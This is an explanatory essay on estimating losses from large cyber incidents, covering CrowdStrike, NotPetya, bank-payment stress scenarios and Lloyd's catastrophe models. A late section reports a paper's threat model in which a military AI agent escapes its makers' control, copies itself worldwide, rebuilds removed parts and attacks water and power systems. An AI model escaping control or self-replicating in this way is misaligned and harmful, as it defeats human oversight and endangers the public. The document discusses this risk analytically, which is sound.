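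Delta sued CrowdStrike, and in May 2025 a judge let part of the case proceed. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to limit any damages to single-digit millions, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. If so, CrowdStrike would pay less than 2% of Delta's loss. Suppliers with contracts like this have less financial reason to prevent a failure than their customers do.

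The insurance company Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft (*CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion*, 2024). It published the estimate five days after the failure, so it relied on a model instead of finished accounts. Health care companies lost an estimated $1.94 billion, banks $1.15 billion and six airlines about $860 million. Delta's own figure is more than half of that airline total, so either the other five lost comparatively little or the airline estimate is too low.

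The $5.4 billion leaves out smaller companies, public bodies and other businesses outside the Fortune 500. It also leaves out knock-on losses, so Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) says the overall impact was probably higher. CyberCube's much lower estimate of $400 million to $1.5 billion, reported by CIO Dive, is for what insurers would pay. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the losses it counted.

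### How NotPetya's costs reached other companies

Knock-on losses can exceed direct ones. In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) studied NotPetya, which reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices. They identified eight listed companies that reported losses totaling $1.8 billion, including $670 million at the drug maker Merck and $400 million at FedEx. They then examined 233 customers of those eight companies.

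The researchers compared each customer with companies of similar size in the same industry and country that did not buy from the victims. For example, they might compare an American maker of medical equipment that shipped with Maersk with one that used a shipping line NotPetya had not hit. The customers' annual profits fell by 1.3 cents per dollar of assets relative to the comparison group, about a quarter of what a typical company in the study earned. Across all customers, this came to $7.3 billion, four times the direct losses.

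The $7.3 billion is much less certain than the $1.8 billion. The study's margin of error for the drop in profits runs from a tenth of the estimate to nearly twice the estimate. MLex reported a customer loss of $15 billion from the same research, about double the 2021 revision's figure. Both totals also leave out private companies, hospitals, government agencies and every company based in Ukraine or Russia. *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (Liberty Street Economics, 2021), the researchers' own summary, cites an estimate of $10 billion for NotPetya's total damage.

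Having other suppliers made a large difference. Customers with no more than four suppliers in the victim's industry lost 2.9 cents per dollar of assets, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the customers' own customers. Many of the affected companies drew on bank credit and avoided cutting jobs or investment. The researchers warn that the damage could have been worse if the attack had also hit the lenders.

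### How a loss model works

A simple model of a future attack multiplies a few numbers:

loss = users × share hit × days down × loss per day × (1 + knock-on losses as a share of direct losses)

Suppose 2,000 hospitals use the same booking system and an attack stops it at 40% of them, or 800. If each loses $1 million a day and knock-on losses add 50%, the total loss is $1.2 billion for each day the system is down. These numbers are invented, but they show how strongly the total loss depends on recovery time.

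| Average time down | Direct loss | Total with knock-on losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $33 million | $50 million |
| 1 day | $800 million | $1.2 billion |
| 10 days | $8 billion | $12 billion |
| 60 days | $48 billion | $72 billion |

Recovery times vary far more than the other numbers in the estimate. Cloudflare's failure in December 2025 lasted 25 minutes, while Ireland's health service took about four months to restore all its servers. By comparison, the loss would be only 2.5 times as large if the attack hit every hospital, and about 3.3 times as large if knock-on losses were four times the direct ones, as in the NotPetya study.

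Recovery also takes longer when more organisations need the same help. If the available engineers can restore 40 hospitals a day, they would need 20 days to restore 800. The average wait would be about 10 days, and the direct loss would be $8 billion. If the attack hit 1,600 hospitals, the average wait would double to about 20 days, so the loss would quadruple to $32 billion.

The loss per day is hard to estimate, even from a real failure. Fortune (2024) reported that, according to Delta's lawyer, 37,000 of the airline's computers had crashed, which makes its loss about $13,500 per computer. Applying that to all 8.5 million affected computers would give $115 billion, which is almost certainly far too high because few computers can ground an aircraft. Some income is also delayed rather than lost. Beiersdorf, a German company hit by NotPetya, said €35 million of its sales had moved from one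 quarter to the next.

A model like this also measures only financial losses, so if a patient died because the nearest hospital had turned an ambulance away, the total would barely change.

### What the large scenarios assume

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used real payment records to study a hypothetical cyberattack. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2020) assumes that one of the five most active US banks can receive payments for a day but not send any, so money piles up there while other banks run short. A bank counts as impaired if its reserves end the day well below their usual level. On average, only 6% of institutions were impaired, but they held 38% of the assets of all banks other than the one attacked. The published version (2022) gives a lower figure of 31% of the network.

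If the attack continued, the shortage would grow from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth. That is more than five times the first day's shortage, so each extra day would do more harm than the one before. The attacked bank would still hold this money, so it would not be a loss like Delta's $500 million. The Federal Reserve could lend to the other banks until payments resumed, but that would be harder if the attack had also damaged the records of who owed what.

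An attack on a shared supplier could spread further. Eisenbach and colleagues assumed the failure of a service provider used by several large and medium-sized banks. On average, this impaired banks holding 60% of the assets. In *Systemic Cyber Risk*, Baker and Lee (2026) later built an index of the American financial system's exposure to cyberattacks. Microsoft, Google, Cisco and Apple were among the technology companies that contributed most to that exposure. The index can track changes in exposure but does not predict the cost of an attack.

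The largest figures come from the London insurance market Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. *Illuminating cyber crime* describes a scenario in which attackers hide malicious code in a routine update to software that financial companies use to verify payments, leaving customers unable to pay for goods and banks unable to clear payments. *Counting the economic cost* estimates the global loss over five years at $2.3 trillion for the mildest version, with a 1-in-30 chance each year, and $16 trillion for the worst, with a 1-in-1,000 chance. The widely quoted $3.5 trillion is an average across three levels of severity.

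The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* says the scenario is not considered likely. Yet an event with a 1-in-30 chance each year has a 64% chance of happening at least once in 30 years. The 1-in-30 figure is hard to check because Lloyd's lists no precedent for any of the scenario's three versions. Even the mildest version would cost 230 times the estimated $10 billion in damage from NotPetya.

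Lloyd's itself gives reasons to doubt the scenario. An attack would have to be extremely sophisticated to stop all payment companies, because most have their own software, with potentially few shared components, and keep different payment systems separate. Lloyd's has a commercial interest in the subject, since its members sell cyber insurance. Its earlier scenarios, in *Extreme cyber-attack could cost as much as Superstorm Sandy* (2017), involved far smaller losses of $53 billion for an attack on a cloud provider and $28.7 billion for attacks on widely used operating systems.

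None of these estimates accounts for current AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a June 2026 International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, discusses AI-driven attacks but gives no loss estimate. Adrian and colleagues are mainly concerned that AI could help attackers find a flaw in shared software and use it against many institutions at almost the same time. In the loss model, this would raise the share of institutions hit, and it could also lengthen recovery if the victims needed the same engineers. The note calls for stress tests that combine long outages with their financial effects, such as banks running short of cash or having to sell assets cheaply.

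| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million, Delta | One airline's net cost | The company's own estimate |
| $5.4 billion, Parametrix | Direct losses of large American companies | A model of a real failure |
| $1.8 billion, Crosignani and colleagues | Losses at eight NotPetya victims | Company reports |
| $7.3 billion, Crosignani and colleagues | Lost profits of the victims' customers | A statistical estimate from company accounts |
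| $1 trillion, Eisenbach and colleagues | Banks' shortage of cash after five days | Real payment records and an assumed attack |
| $3.5 trillion, Lloyd's | Global economic loss over five years | An assumed attack and modelled effects |

### Could AI agents cause a lasting collapse?

All these scenarios assume that services eventually recover. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that a military AI agent could make recovery much harder. Dubber and Lazar expect states to build agents that can attack electricity, water and fuel supplies without human direction, and to deploy them too early for fear of falling behind. An agent that escaped its makers' control could copy itself around the world and spread parts of its model across many machines. Defenders would have to find every part, because the remaining parts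 could rebuild the missing ones and attack again.

Dubber and Lazar call this a catastrophic risk, but they don't estimate its cost or say how long services would be down. They wrote that there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent, and that the hardest stage to automate was choosing and carrying out the final attack. AI has since improved at that stage, but even the systems behind JadePuffer and the Zero Energy break-ins did not have to survive for months while defenders hunted for them.

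Whether the damage lasted would depend on how fast the agent could stop services compared with how fast people could restore them. Suppose operators restore 10% of the stopped water plants each day, while the agent stops 1% of the working ones. The share of plants out of service would settle at about 9% for as long as the agent kept attacking. If the agent could stop 10% a day, half would be out. But if operators also blocked the agent's way in each time they restored a plant, the share would fall towards zero.

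Differences between systems would slow the agent down. Utilities use different controllers and configure them differently, and Adrian and colleagues note that AI is less effective against custom-built systems. But the experimental AI worm showed that this variety is a weaker barrier than it used to be.

Physical safeguards, such as mechanical valves and hand-operated circuit breakers, are harder for an agent to overcome. Dubber and Lazar recommend them but warn that many operators lack them because of the cost or because they trust their digital defences.

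Past attacks on power systems caused short disruptions. After the 2015 attack in Ukraine, crews restored electricity within about six hours, and an attack on Kyiv's supply a year later caused a blackout of about an hour. The British power plant that hackers reached in 2026 was shut for four days. None of these attacks is publicly known to have destroyed equipment that is slow to replace, such as large transformers, which are usually made to order and can take more than a year to arrive. An attack that destroyed many transformers could cause shortages for months, even if defenders removed the AI agent on the first day.

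Dubber and Lazar point out that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of companies without anyone noticing in time, so defenders might also miss an agent copying such a large model. The agent would need GPUs to keep running, as the experimental worm did, but it would need far fewer to attack a few thousand utilities than to take over the whole internet. The need for GPUs therefore protects a single industry less than it protects the internet as a whole.

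Former officials and security experts interviewed for Axios' *The Big One* differ on how much damage an attack could do. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expects attackers to choose a few targets or one industry, because using their best tools on everything would waste them. Former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta worries that attackers could disable backup systems to delay recovery. Both could be right, since a narrow attack can still cause a long outage. But Mandia's argument depends on somebody controlling the attack, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, raised the possibility that a state could lose control of an AI agent and cause an outage by accident.

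### What no past event has tested

The worst scenarios depend on several conditions that no past event has tested on a large scale:

- **Attackers who keep interfering with repairs at thousands of organisations.** CrowdStrike's customers knew what was wrong, and nobody was trying to stop them from fixing it.
- **Banks that fail along with their customers.** NotPetya's indirect victims could still borrow.
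- **A long payments outage with damaged records.** The Federal Reserve can lend to a bank that is short of cash, but it has never had to do so while several large banks' records were unreliable.
- **Power, communications and payments that all fail together.** Repair crews need fuel, phones and spare parts, so each failure could delay the repair of the others.
- **An AI agent that survives a worldwide effort to remove it.** The experimental worm had no defenders to evade.

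Damage models can also underestimate how well people improvise. Maersk's shipping volume fell by only 20% while it rebuilt its network after NotPetya, because staff handled the rest by hand. But Maersk's banks and most of its customers were still operating normally, which would not be true in the worst scenarios.
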